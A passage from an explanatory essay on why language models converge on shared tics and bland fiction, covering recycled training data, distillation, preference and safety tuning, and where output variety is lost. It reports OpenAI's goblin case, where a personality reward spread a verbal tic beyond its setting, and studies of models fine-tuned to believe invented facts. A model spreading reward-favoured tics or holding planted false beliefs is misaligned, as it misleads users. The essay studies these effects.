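The rising share suggests that the later datasets are more concentrated, but it doesn't measure what each stage did to the model. About 70% of the stories with one of these words were in the SFT data, because that dataset is much larger. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, training on those pairs wouldn't consistently push the model towards lighthouses. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, so OLMo didn't necessarily learn to imitate the stories in the reinforcement learning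 dataset.

Hamilton and Mimno also say that all current models have probably used the preference data that contains these words. They are inferring this, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish their tuning data. OLMo's figures can't explain why Claude writes about lighthouses even more often than OLMo does.

### The goblin loop

A company can check its own training records, and OpenAI did so when ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Use of "gremlin" had also risen, by 52%, after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4 and found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

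Part of this came from the personality's instructions to use playful language. OpenAI also compared reinforcement learning outputs written for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with those words.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The same proportion can mean far fewer extra mentions, since the word was rarer in ordinary answers to begin with. The rise is still good evidence that a reward for one setting changed the model's behaviour in others.

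OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as SFT examples.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the tic.

The comparison of rewards supports the first two steps, and the rising count during training supports the third. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics.

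The evidence for the last step is weaker. GPT-5.5 used the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, as expected if it had learned them from recycled answers. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward itself may also have contributed. Training the same model with and without the recycled answers would separate the two causes, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The analysis is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't inspect the data.

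OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

The goblins show how hard it can be to separate the explanations. Searching only GPT-5.5's SFT data would have suggested that the examples were the cause, but according to OpenAI, those examples contained goblins because of an earlier reward. The same could be true of the Elaras in OLMo's tuning data, if the models that wrote those stories had already been preference-tuned.

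### How a habit could spread between companies

The goblin loop stayed within one company, but rival models also share many small habits. *Antislop* (2025) examined 67 models and listed the 120 words that each one overused most compared with human writing. "Flickered" was on the list for 98.5% of the models, and "gaze" for 80.6%. Some other common words, such as "containment" and "addendum", may reflect the stories the researchers requested more than any house style.

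Habits spread most directly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. A developer can also do this without choosing a teacher, by training on a public dataset such as WildChat, which contains a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's side of those conversations learns to write like ChatGPT.

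Hamilton attributes the recurring lighthouse keeper to WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. In *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026), he says that 166 of the conversations contain the name Elias, in the familiar lighthouse style. By his account, models trained on WildChat copied the name and style, and developers then used those models to write newer datasets. He compares this spread to a virus, and current models to a family tree with GPT-3.5 at its root.

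His own data gives this mixed support. WildChat and datasets derived from it supply about three-quarters of the stories in OLMo's tuning data, and at least half of the stories that contain one of the 11 words. But only 2.6% of the WildChat-derived stories contain such a word, compared with 20.4% in one instruction-following dataset. If the habit did begin with WildChat, something must have strengthened it as it passed into later data. Claude almost never uses the name Elias, which also suggests that a model can adopt the lighthouse without adopting Elias as its keeper.

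Many developers use a language model to choose between answers because it is cheaper than paying people. If several companies use the same judge, they will all tune towards its preferences, which could make their models alike even if no company copied another's text. Researchers could test this by tuning two different base models with the same judge and another pair with different judges, then seeing which pair became more alike.

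Model output can also get into base training through the web. Cole found the name Elias Thorne in self-published books, ambient albums and fake news stories, and Daniel May, a software engineer, found it listed as the author of cancer handbooks. Some of this text will probably end up in the next collection of web pages, and earlier collections may already contain model output. "Elara" appears about 40 times as often in OLMo's web fiction as in the Reddit stories, although fantasy writers could have supplied some of those Elaras.

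Image models come to share a style for similar reasons, but the evidence is less direct. Pick-a-Pic and the first stage of Krea 2's preference tuning both use synthetic pictures, so even the preferred picture in a pair may have the AI look. A generator trained only on which of the two is better learns little about how either differs from a photograph.

### Training rivals on the same text

The most direct test of shared data comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. They then fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. This reduced the classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two models' texts from 96.5% to 59.8%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

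They also ran the reverse experiment, training one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The differences it detected depended far more on which model wrote the tuning examples than on which base model was trained on them.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models could be distinguished even after training on exactly the same data, and that changing the random seed alone could be enough to tell them apart. The fall to 59.8% is more impressive because a classifier can pick up differences that no reader would notice.

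*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) used embeddings to measure how similar a model's answers were to its teacher's before and after distillation. Training on the teacher's answers raised average similarity from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen model and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama model. The gains look modest partly because similarity was already high before training, as one would expect when both models answer the same prompts.

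Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) give a more specific example in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*. They studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to treat invented facts as true. The facts covered five unrelated subjects, including baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents, and it often used the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. For four of the subjects, she appeared in 24.6% to 56.0% of the documents.

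Brzozowski and colleagues then gave the tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models an almost empty prompt, such as "The", and let them continue. Dr. Rodriguez appeared in the output of all three families, although nobody had intended to teach the models about her. She was an archaeological chemist in one case and a chief technology officer in another.

This shows that a stock character can pass from one company's model into several others, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would meet her. To expose what fine-tuning had added, the researchers chose each token using

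$$(1+\beta)\ln p_{\text{tuned}} - \beta \ln p_{\text{base}}$$

With their setting of $\beta = 1$, a token that fine-tuning had made ten times as likely gets another tenfold boost relative to one whose probability hadn't changed. They also left out the usual chat format. Dr. Rodriguez appeared only 0.5% of the time in the baking documents but in 49% of the outputs, which Brzozowski and colleagues treat as an anomaly.

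### Whether commercial models are converging

These experiments show how shared text can affect style, but commercial models may share much less of it. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written an answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If all five had learned mainly from the same examples, its accuracy should have been much lower.

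Tuning may have made some rival models easier to tell apart. The classifier distinguished four tuned open models with 96.3% accuracy and their base versions with 87.3%. The two sets of models answered different prompts, though, so tuning may not explain all of the gap.

Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on answers from all but one model, then had them attribute the omitted model's answers to one of the others. The classifiers attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models tended to be more similar than most to models from other companies. Both results could mean that rivals learned from ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT has the most average style, since a classifier that has to choose a known model will choose the one with the closest style.

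*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to detect distillation by comparing models' responses and by tricking models into contradicting themselves about their identity. It concluded that most models were highly distilled, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. The identity test is weak evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, some of the trick prompts use role-play or strong hints, which could themselves cause the confusion. A model might also call itself ChatGPT because its training data included many ChatGPT conversations from the web.

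If recycled text were steadily spreading among companies, their models should become more alike over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from five open families, released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, structure and style. Within each model, answers became more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models also changed significantly on 21 measures, and they grew on 14 of those.

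Embedding similarity, the usual measure, missed most of this. It did show different models becoming more alike, in line with an earlier study that Qiu and colleagues cite, but embeddings mostly capture broad meaning. When people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, their ratings correlated at 0.42 with whole-answer embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matched individual sentences. Embeddings were hardly related to how people judged the form of the answers.

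The results make it less likely that rival models are increasingly learning from one common source of text, because in Sun and colleagues' experiments, models trained on another model's answers also picked up its wording. The results fit better with each company recycling its own output, as OpenAI did with the goblins, which would make each model more repetitive but no more like its rivals. However, the five families don't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and Qiu and colleagues didn't have data that could test this explanation.

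### Why this isn't model collapse

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) summarises *model collapse* as a process in which models trained repeatedly on synthetic data gradually lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. The spread of lighthouse stories is a different process, although people sometimes call it model collapse.

Suppose 1% of human stories are about beekeepers. A sample of 100 stories has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on such a sample wouldn't learn to write about beekeepers, and neither would a later model trained only on its stories. Adding human stories to each new training set could reintroduce the subject.

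Distillation can spread a style in a single round of training, and it makes the student more like the teacher even if neither loses much variety. Model collapse takes several generations and can happen without companies copying one another. If two companies each trained only on their own models' output, their models could collapse onto different plots.

Model collapse also has trouble explaining why lighthouses became so common in stories. If each generation copies the last one's stories at random, without favouring any, a plot's expected share stays the same. Common plots usually replace rare ones, and a plot's chance of eventually taking over equals its original share. If lighthouses started in 0.09% of stories, as on Reddit, that chance was less than one in a thousand, so something must have favoured them.

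### How a few examples could dominate

The same problem arises with OLMo's tuning data, where fewer than 4% of stories contain any of the 11 words. A model that imitated the collection as a whole would use them just as rarely. Hamilton and Mimno therefore say the data's proportions can't explain the result, and they suspect that tuning favours the safest stories.

But a model learns which stories go with which requests, and most people who ask a chatbot for fiction want something specific. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a WildChat user who asked for many versions of one time-travel story, supplying the names, the backstory and even the purchase of a scarf. A model learns little from stories like this about what to write when the user gives no details.

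Suppose only 500 of the 78,958 stories answered a prompt that simply asked for a story, and 250 of those featured a lighthouse. Those 250 would be 0.3% of all the stories, but a model that imitated its examples perfectly would still mention a lighthouse in half its responses to such prompts. Hamilton and Mimno didn't report the rate for these prompts, but they found the lighthouse stories concentrated in topics full of generic fiction, where one would expect the responses to appear.

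A few examples could also have a large effect if the base model already leans towards the same idea. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. The model still clearly favoured certain metaphors for most of those topics, such as a river for time. They then added one metaphor for each of five topics and asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each.

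When the added example used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, compared with only 1% to 12% for the sixth most common image when the example used that instead. The experiment also included unlikely comparisons with food. After seeing one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model never used that comparison and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

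Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time from only five to seven copies, less than 1% of the training examples. But this metaphor was unusually easy to teach, because the test prompt was identical to the prompt in the added examples and the model went through the training data up to 15 times.

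If the model already had a latent preference for the lighthouse image, a small number of tuning stories could have brought it out. There is a hint of such a preference in the base version of Qwen3 8B, which compared hope to a lighthouse in 34% of completions when the prompt opened like a chatbot's reply. But Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 saw text resembling chatbot answers during base training, so it may have learned even this comparison from recycled model output.

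Preference tuning could then make lighthouse stories common, since a modest majority preference can greatly increase the share of a rare kind of story when the KL penalty is weak. This could happen even if the judges don't care about lighthouses, because they might prefer calm, tidy stories, which include lighthouses more often than other stories do.

Because OLMo 3's tuning data is public, researchers could test these explanations by removing the 3,053 stories, repeating the tuning and asking for stories again. If the lighthouses disappeared, those examples were necessary, even if something else amplified them. If lighthouses still appeared, the preference must have come from the base model or the rest of the tuning process.

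## The view that safety tuning makes content bland

Removing the lighthouse stories from OLMo's tuning data would leave its safety tuning in place, and Hamilton and Mimno suspect that safety tuning favours harmless stories like these. A broader version of their idea is that training a model to avoid violence, sex, cruelty and prejudice also makes it avoid acceptable material that resembles them. Such a model would still write a crime story, but with shorter quarrels, kinder villains and a happier ending than the user wanted.

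### How a penalty for harm could soften a harmless story

A safety reward often comes from a model that estimates how harmful an answer is. Suppose a developer subtracts this estimate, $s(y)$, from a score for helpfulness, $h(y)$, with a weight $\lambda$. Putting the result into the formula for the best possible tuned model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; e^{h(y)/\beta}\; e^{-\lambda s(y)/\beta}$$

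Suppose a model opens half its stories with a murder in a village and half with a lighthouse keeper finding a letter, and judges like both equally. The safety model gives the murder story a 5% chance of being harmful and the lighthouse story a 1% chance, both far too low to justify a refusal. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, tuning still makes the lighthouse story about 55 ($e^4$) times as likely as the murder story, so it appears 98% of the time.

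That value of $\beta$ is realistic, although its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reports that Meta used 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

Demonstrations and preference pairs could have a similar effect without an explicit harm score. If the preferred answer to a violent request is usually gentle, training makes gentle wording more likely. That change could spread to other requests, because the network uses many of the same parameters to answer them. In the case of OpenAI's goblins, a reward for one personality also changed the model's behaviour outside it.

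But the same mechanism works for any reward that favours calm, pleasant text. Raters who never thought about safety could create the same 0.04 gap if they enjoyed the murder story slightly less. A soft story therefore isn't evidence of safety tuning unless something else rules out raters' ordinary taste as the cause.

### Reviews that are nearly always positive

Product reviews are useful for testing this view because a complaint about a product is safe. Mohammadi compared Llama-2-7B, a base model, with its chat version. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. A program called VADER scored the reviews from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The base model's scores were mostly positive but ranged from −0.75 to 0.97, while nearly all the chat model's scores were close to 1.

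Part of the difference comes from length. VADER adds up ratings for the words in a text and converts the total $x$ to $x/\sqrt{x^2+15}$, so a longer review gets a more extreme score even if its tone is the same. A review with a total of 3 scores 0.61, and one four times as long with the same density of positive words scores 0.95. The chat model's reviews averaged 457 characters and the base model's 109. But length can't turn a negative score into a positive one, so it doesn't explain why the chat model's reviews contained so few complaints.

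The paper's subtitle, *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*, attributes the loss of variety to training against bias and toxicity. The customers that the models invented make this hard to believe. The chat model's customers were nearly all women aged 28 to 35, and they covered only six of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The base model's customers were about 80% male, but they ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 types. Training against toxicity doesn't explain the absence of older customers, and training against bias should have discouraged such a lopsided group.

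The loss of variety extended to plain biography. Mohammadi had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between continuations, measured by shared words, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. Mohammadi concludes that tuning blocked many continuations unrelated to toxic or biased content. Meta's reward for the chat model combined a helpfulness score with a safety score, so the comparison can't show which score was responsible.

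In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) used human reviews as a baseline, taking ten for each of 742 books on the review site Goodreads. They asked several models for ten reviews of every book and used a classifier to label each review positive or negative. Their strictest category contains books whose share of positive reviews was above 0.95, which means all ten were positive.

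| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews | Equivalent share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B (base) | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna-13B (supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat (RLHF) | 82.1% | 98% |

The last column gives the share of reviews that would have to be positive to produce each result, if every book were equally likely to get a positive one. Requiring all ten reviews to be positive turns moderate differences in tone into huge differences in the middle column. Tuning clearly made the reviews more positive, but the base model and the human reviewers were already fairly positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more positive than Llama and wrote only positive reviews.

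Vicuna complicates the safety explanation. Its developers made it from Llama 2 using supervised fine-tuning alone, with no reward for safety or anything else, and its reviews still became much more positive. But it was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it could have learned a habit that ChatGPT acquired from its own safety tuning.

When Wu and colleagues prompted Llama-2-chat to write as a particular named person, the share of books with only positive reviews fell to 58.1%. This suggests that at least some of the positivity was a default tone that a prompt could change.

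The study's best evidence for the safety-tuning explanation is that a topic with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" was much less common in Llama-2-chat's reviews than in human ones. Wu and colleagues consider RLHF the likely cause. A simpler explanation is that someone who has just finished a crime novel can describe the crime, while a model that has memorised little of the plot has to write about the prose and the characters. The base model would be a better comparison than human readers, since it has presumably memorised about as much of each plot as the chat model.

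### Conflict and surprise in continued stories

Reviews reveal little about how models handle fiction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Narrative Flattening* using four versions of OLMo 32B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The models continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can post fiction. The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and collected five continuations from each model at each point. A classifier gave every sentence one emotional label.

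The table shows approximate results for the *New Yorker* stories, with the original endings as the human baseline.

| Label | Human endings | Base model | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The fully tuned model was bland compared with the human writers, but much of what tuning removed was excess. The base model was melodramatic, with more than twice the human rate of conflict.

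Li and colleagues consider the objection that tuning only did what a good editor does. They answer that tuning overshot, making the model's stories too muted and leaving them further from human levels of emotion than before. Their figures don't support this when measured in percentage points. Compared with the human stories, the base model had 27 points too much conflict, while the tuned model had 12.5 points too little. The gap for surprise and curiosity shrank from 12 points to 8, and the gap for neutral sentences stayed at about 16. Their answer is more convincing for style. The tuned model's stylistic distance from the human stories was about twice the base model's, and variation in style between stories fell from six times the human level to about half that level.

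Conflict, surprise and curiosity together account for about 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings. OLMo's tuned version fell to about 20%, half the human level, but post-training does not always reduce the share that far. Tuning reduced it from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, which almost matched the human writers, from 68.4% to 35.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55.1% to 32.8% for Gemma 3 12B.

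The size of the shortfall also depends on the human writers. Only 26.5% of sentences in the workshop stories and 23.2% in those from StoryStar conveyed conflict, surprise or curiosity. The tuned OLMo model fell short of these figures by about 7 and 6 points respectively, compared with 21 points for *The New Yorker*, because it wrote at roughly the same emotional level whichever stories it was continuing. A user with a StoryStar draft would lose much less than one with a *New Yorker* draft, if readers notice such differences, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

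Safety tuning could explain part of this pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, conflict fell sharply, while sadness and warmth, which are seldom harmful, changed little. But surprise and curiosity are harmless too, and they also became less common, as did abrupt changes of subject. Li and colleagues measured how much the jumps in meaning between sentences varied in size, and this fell from 0.105 in human endings to 0.096 for the base model and 0.081 for the fully tuned one. An aversion to harmful content would explain only the loss of conflict, whereas a general preference for calm, orderly prose would explain all these changes.

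The prompts also differed, so some of the first drop may come from the format. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned versions received a chat-style instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues say they can't tell which training data or reward caused the changes. Their list of possible causes includes annotators who prefer conventional writing and training examples full of task-oriented prose, but not safety data.

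### Resolved endings

A writer can also "play it safe" by taking no artistic risks, even with subjects that nobody would censor. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in this sense. The study compared the protagonists of 200 human stories from Reddit with those of 4,400 stories by eight models, most of them small or a few years old. A language model wrote a prompt based on each human story, and the eight models wrote stories from these prompts. Another model then classified each protagonist using eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple and transparent or opaque.

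Most human stories left something about the protagonist unresolved, but most model stories did not. The models' protagonists were also more likely to fit a familiar type, to change during the story and to symbolise an idea. Brei and colleagues conjecture that such characters help to convey a moral lesson, but they didn't check whether the stories had morals.

Instructing the models to write "a complete short story" may have encouraged tidy endings. The classifications are also somewhat subjective. The experts who labelled the test stories had an agreement score of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tidy endings were also far from universal, as only 59% of the models' science-fiction and fantasy protagonists had a resolved story.

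Even if the tendency is real, it doesn't show that safety tuning is the cause. An open ending isn't dangerous, so a safety reward wouldn't directly penalise it, and any effect of safety tuning would have to be indirect. For example, developers might teach a model to handle violent requests by training it on stories in which the violence leads to remorse and a lesson, and the model might then use that structure everywhere. Checking this would require stories from base models, which the study doesn't include.

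### Villains who shout instead of scheming

Villains are a more direct test because the user has asked for bad behaviour. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), leading models of the time played 800 characters in scenes from existing stories. The characters were divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. A language model listed each inconsistency between a performance and the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5.

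The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues attribute this decline to safety tuning. It was consistent but small. Under the scoring formula, each extra point of severity lowers the score by 0.5 to 0.6, so the gap between paragons and villains amounts to about one more minor slip per character.

Almost three-quarters of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish and manipulative but not necessarily malicious. If models were mainly avoiding cruelty and violence, the largest drop should have come between the egoists and the villains. Yi and colleagues argue that selfishness and deceit conflict with training for helpfulness and honesty. That may be right, in which case much of the effect would come from training a model to be a good assistant, and relaxing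 the rules on violent fiction wouldn't remove that part.

Some failures were aggressive rather than mild. In one scene from a fantasy series, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their battle of wits into a shouting match, with insults, shoving and physical threats. Yi and colleagues suggest that its guardrails penalise deception more than aggression. But scheming may also be harder to write, because the writer has to hide the plan from the other characters while letting readers follow it. Letting seven models reason before answering didn't help. Their villain scores averaged 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

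The results for individual traits don't fit the safety explanation well. Negative traits did receive a higher average penalty than positive ones, 3.41 compared with 3.16. Among the villains, however, loyal ones received an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.39 for manipulative ones and 3.33 for cruel ones. Only 23 villains were loyal, but if the difficulty were in portraying bad traits, loyalty should be easy to portray. Loyal villains may be difficult because their loyalty to some people conflicts with their malice towards others. Violence doesn't predict difficulty well either, since the most penalised villain, John Beecham from *The Alienist*, and one of the least penalised, Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, are both violent.

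Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety tuning are affected most, citing Claude Opus 4.1's 16th place among 18 entries in their villain ranking. But they have no measure of how much safety tuning each model received, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked even lower. The Claude models' decline was not unusual either. From the flawed but good characters to the egoists, Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.45 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.48, compared with an average of 0.43. Grok 4's score fell by 0.56 and Qwen3-Max's by 0.65.

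### Whether lighthouse stories are the safest ones

Much of the fiction Hamilton and Mimno found in OLMo 3's tuning data was fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and several topics often included adult content or crude humour. OLMo rarely writes such material itself. From this, they conjecture that tuning trains models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the "safest" stories as the default. They didn't test this idea. It also combines two different aims, because avoiding a famous cartoon character protects the developer from a lawsuit but doesn't make the story less harmful.

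One detail in their data gives the idea a little support. Of all the sources they list, WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, had the highest share of stories containing one of the 11 lighthouse-story words, at 22.8%. However, that is about 23 stories out of only 101, and an instruction-following dataset with no particular connection to safety had nearly the same share, at 20.4%.

Avoidance also can't produce the result by itself. The tuning data contained 75,905 stories without any of the 11 words. Even if safety tuning stopped the model from imitating 90% of those and left every lighthouse-type story untouched, the lighthouse-type stories would make up only 29% of the remainder. They made up 88.3% of what the four tested models wrote. To reach 88.3%, tuning would have to rule out all but about 400 of the other stories. Many of those must be harmless, since a story about a football match or a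 lost dog doesn't need adult content or a copyrighted character.

The conjecture therefore needs a second step that favours lighthouses over other harmless stories. A graded harm score could do this if it consistently rated lighthouse stories slightly safer than stories about lost dogs. A preference for gentle, well-made fiction could also do it, as could a few training examples that answered a request for a story with no further details. Safety tuning might remove rowdier stories while something else makes the model favour lighthouses.

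### Separating safety from helpfulness

None of these studies varies the safety data alone. Mohammadi, Wu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues compare base models with models trained to follow instructions, please raters and avoid harm all at once. Brei and colleagues and Yi and colleagues don't include base models. A helpfulness reward could produce most of the same results, because raters may prefer a friendly review, a clear ending or a courteous character for reasons unrelated to safety.

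Ordinary preferences can discourage unpleasant content in image models. In Guo and colleagues' tests, HPSv3 usually scored a smiling face above an angry or frightened one, even when the prompt specified anger or fear. Its raters chose the pictures they preferred, and such choices are enough to teach a model to score cheerful faces higher. A generator tuned to raise such a score could therefore become bland even if the reward had no safety term.

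A decisive experiment would tune two copies of one base model on the same helpfulness data with the same KL penalty. One copy would also receive safety examples, and the other would receive the same number of neutral examples to keep the amount of training equal. Researchers would then ask both models for reviews, stories and continuations that no policy forbids, and compare their conflict, sentiment and endings. Safety data would be the cause if only the model trained on it softened its stories, but not if both models were equally soft.

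A third copy could show which safety examples affect fiction. Its safety data would cover only dangerous practical requests, such as how to make a weapon, and not requests for violent or sexual fiction. If it wrote lively villains but still declined to help with weapons, developers could keep the most important protections without making fiction milder.

Outside researchers could run a version of this with OLMo's public tuning data. The same design would work for images. Researchers would train one copy of a model on preference pairs that penalise violent or sexual pictures and another copy on neutral pairs. They would then prompt both for acceptable but unpleasant subjects, such as a funeral, a shipwreck or an angry face.

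Researchers could also test the safety explanation without training a generator. They could write pairs of harmless stories that differ only in how much the characters quarrel, then score them with a safety model and a separate helpfulness model. If only the safety model scored the calmer versions higher, that would support the safety explanation. If the helpfulness model favoured them just as strongly, removing the safety score would do little to bring back conflict.

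## Which training stage removes variety, and how much of the loss is improvement

Comparing versions of a model saved after each training stage can narrow down where the variety disappeared. Comparing only the base model with the finished chatbot can't isolate the effect of safety tuning or any other part of post-training. Some of the loss may be an improvement, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers.

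### The model that never had RLHF

The argument about which training stage removes variety began in 2022, when people experimenting with OpenAI's models noticed that text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model, kept giving nearly the same answer to questions that allowed many. When they asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. They wrongly blamed RLHF for the difference, and their explanation spread widely.

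But OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality, rather than training it with RLHF. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, which didn't favour 97 on the same prompt.

A later round of tests compared both models with code-davinci-002, the base model they were actually built on. Over four prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices weren't consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. The testers said they knew of no strong reason why RLHF should cause more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning. If anything, they expected less, because RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which supervised fine-tuning usually lacks.

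Four prompts are limited evidence for that conclusion. Two of them imitated the output of a computer program, and earlier experiments had found that text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly when imitating a program. People who used both tuned models to write poetry also found the RLHF model more repetitive and hard to stop from rhyming.

Text-davinci-002's collapse also involved human preferences. Suppose a model writes half its answers in style A and half in style B, and labellers give top marks to 30% of the A answers and 10% of the B answers. The top-rated answers are then 75% A, and a model that imitates them perfectly will use A 75% of the time. Repeating the procedure with the new model would raise that to 90%. The labellers' preferences cause all of the narrowing in this example, even though the training method is supervised fine-tuning.

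### Single tokens and whole answers

Asking a model for a random number tests the variety of a single choice, which can be very different from the variety of a story. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured both after each step of a controlled training process. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs differently.

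According to an anecdote from OpenAI, researchers there accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party, though the events leading there usually made sense. Such a model could have many plausible next words at every point in a story and still produce only one plot.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the first token of a 500-token story selects one of 50 plots with equal probability, and every later token is certain. The average uncertainty per token is tiny, but the model can write 50 different stories. Ranking these two models by the spread of their next-token probabilities would put them in the wrong order for someone who wanted varied plots.

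### Where OLMo loses its variety

OLMo's developers publish a version of the model after each training stage, so researchers can measure how much variety whole answers lose at each stage. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 53 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with 50 human responses. Base models often respond to such prompts with repetitive text or something that isn't a story, so the researchers also gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human response. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt.

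In all five pairs of base and tuned models tested, the tuned version was less varied. Measurements of the intermediate stages in two generations of OLMo showed that supervised fine-tuning reduced variety, but DPO had a much stronger effect on how much of the range of human stories the model covered. A final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, made little difference.

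The drop at supervised fine-tuning coincides with a change of format, since the base model continued plain text while the tuned versions received a chat prompt. The chat format alone reduced variety in the finished models, so it may explain part of the drop. The DPO result doesn't have this problem because the models before and after DPO both used the chat format.

The newer OLMo 3 gives a different result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. It collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety as the average distance between their embeddings.

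The versions come from three training routes. *Think* trains a model to reason in writing before it answers, and the researchers measured only its final answers. *Instruct* trains one to answer directly. *RL-Zero* applies reinforcement learning to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

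| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

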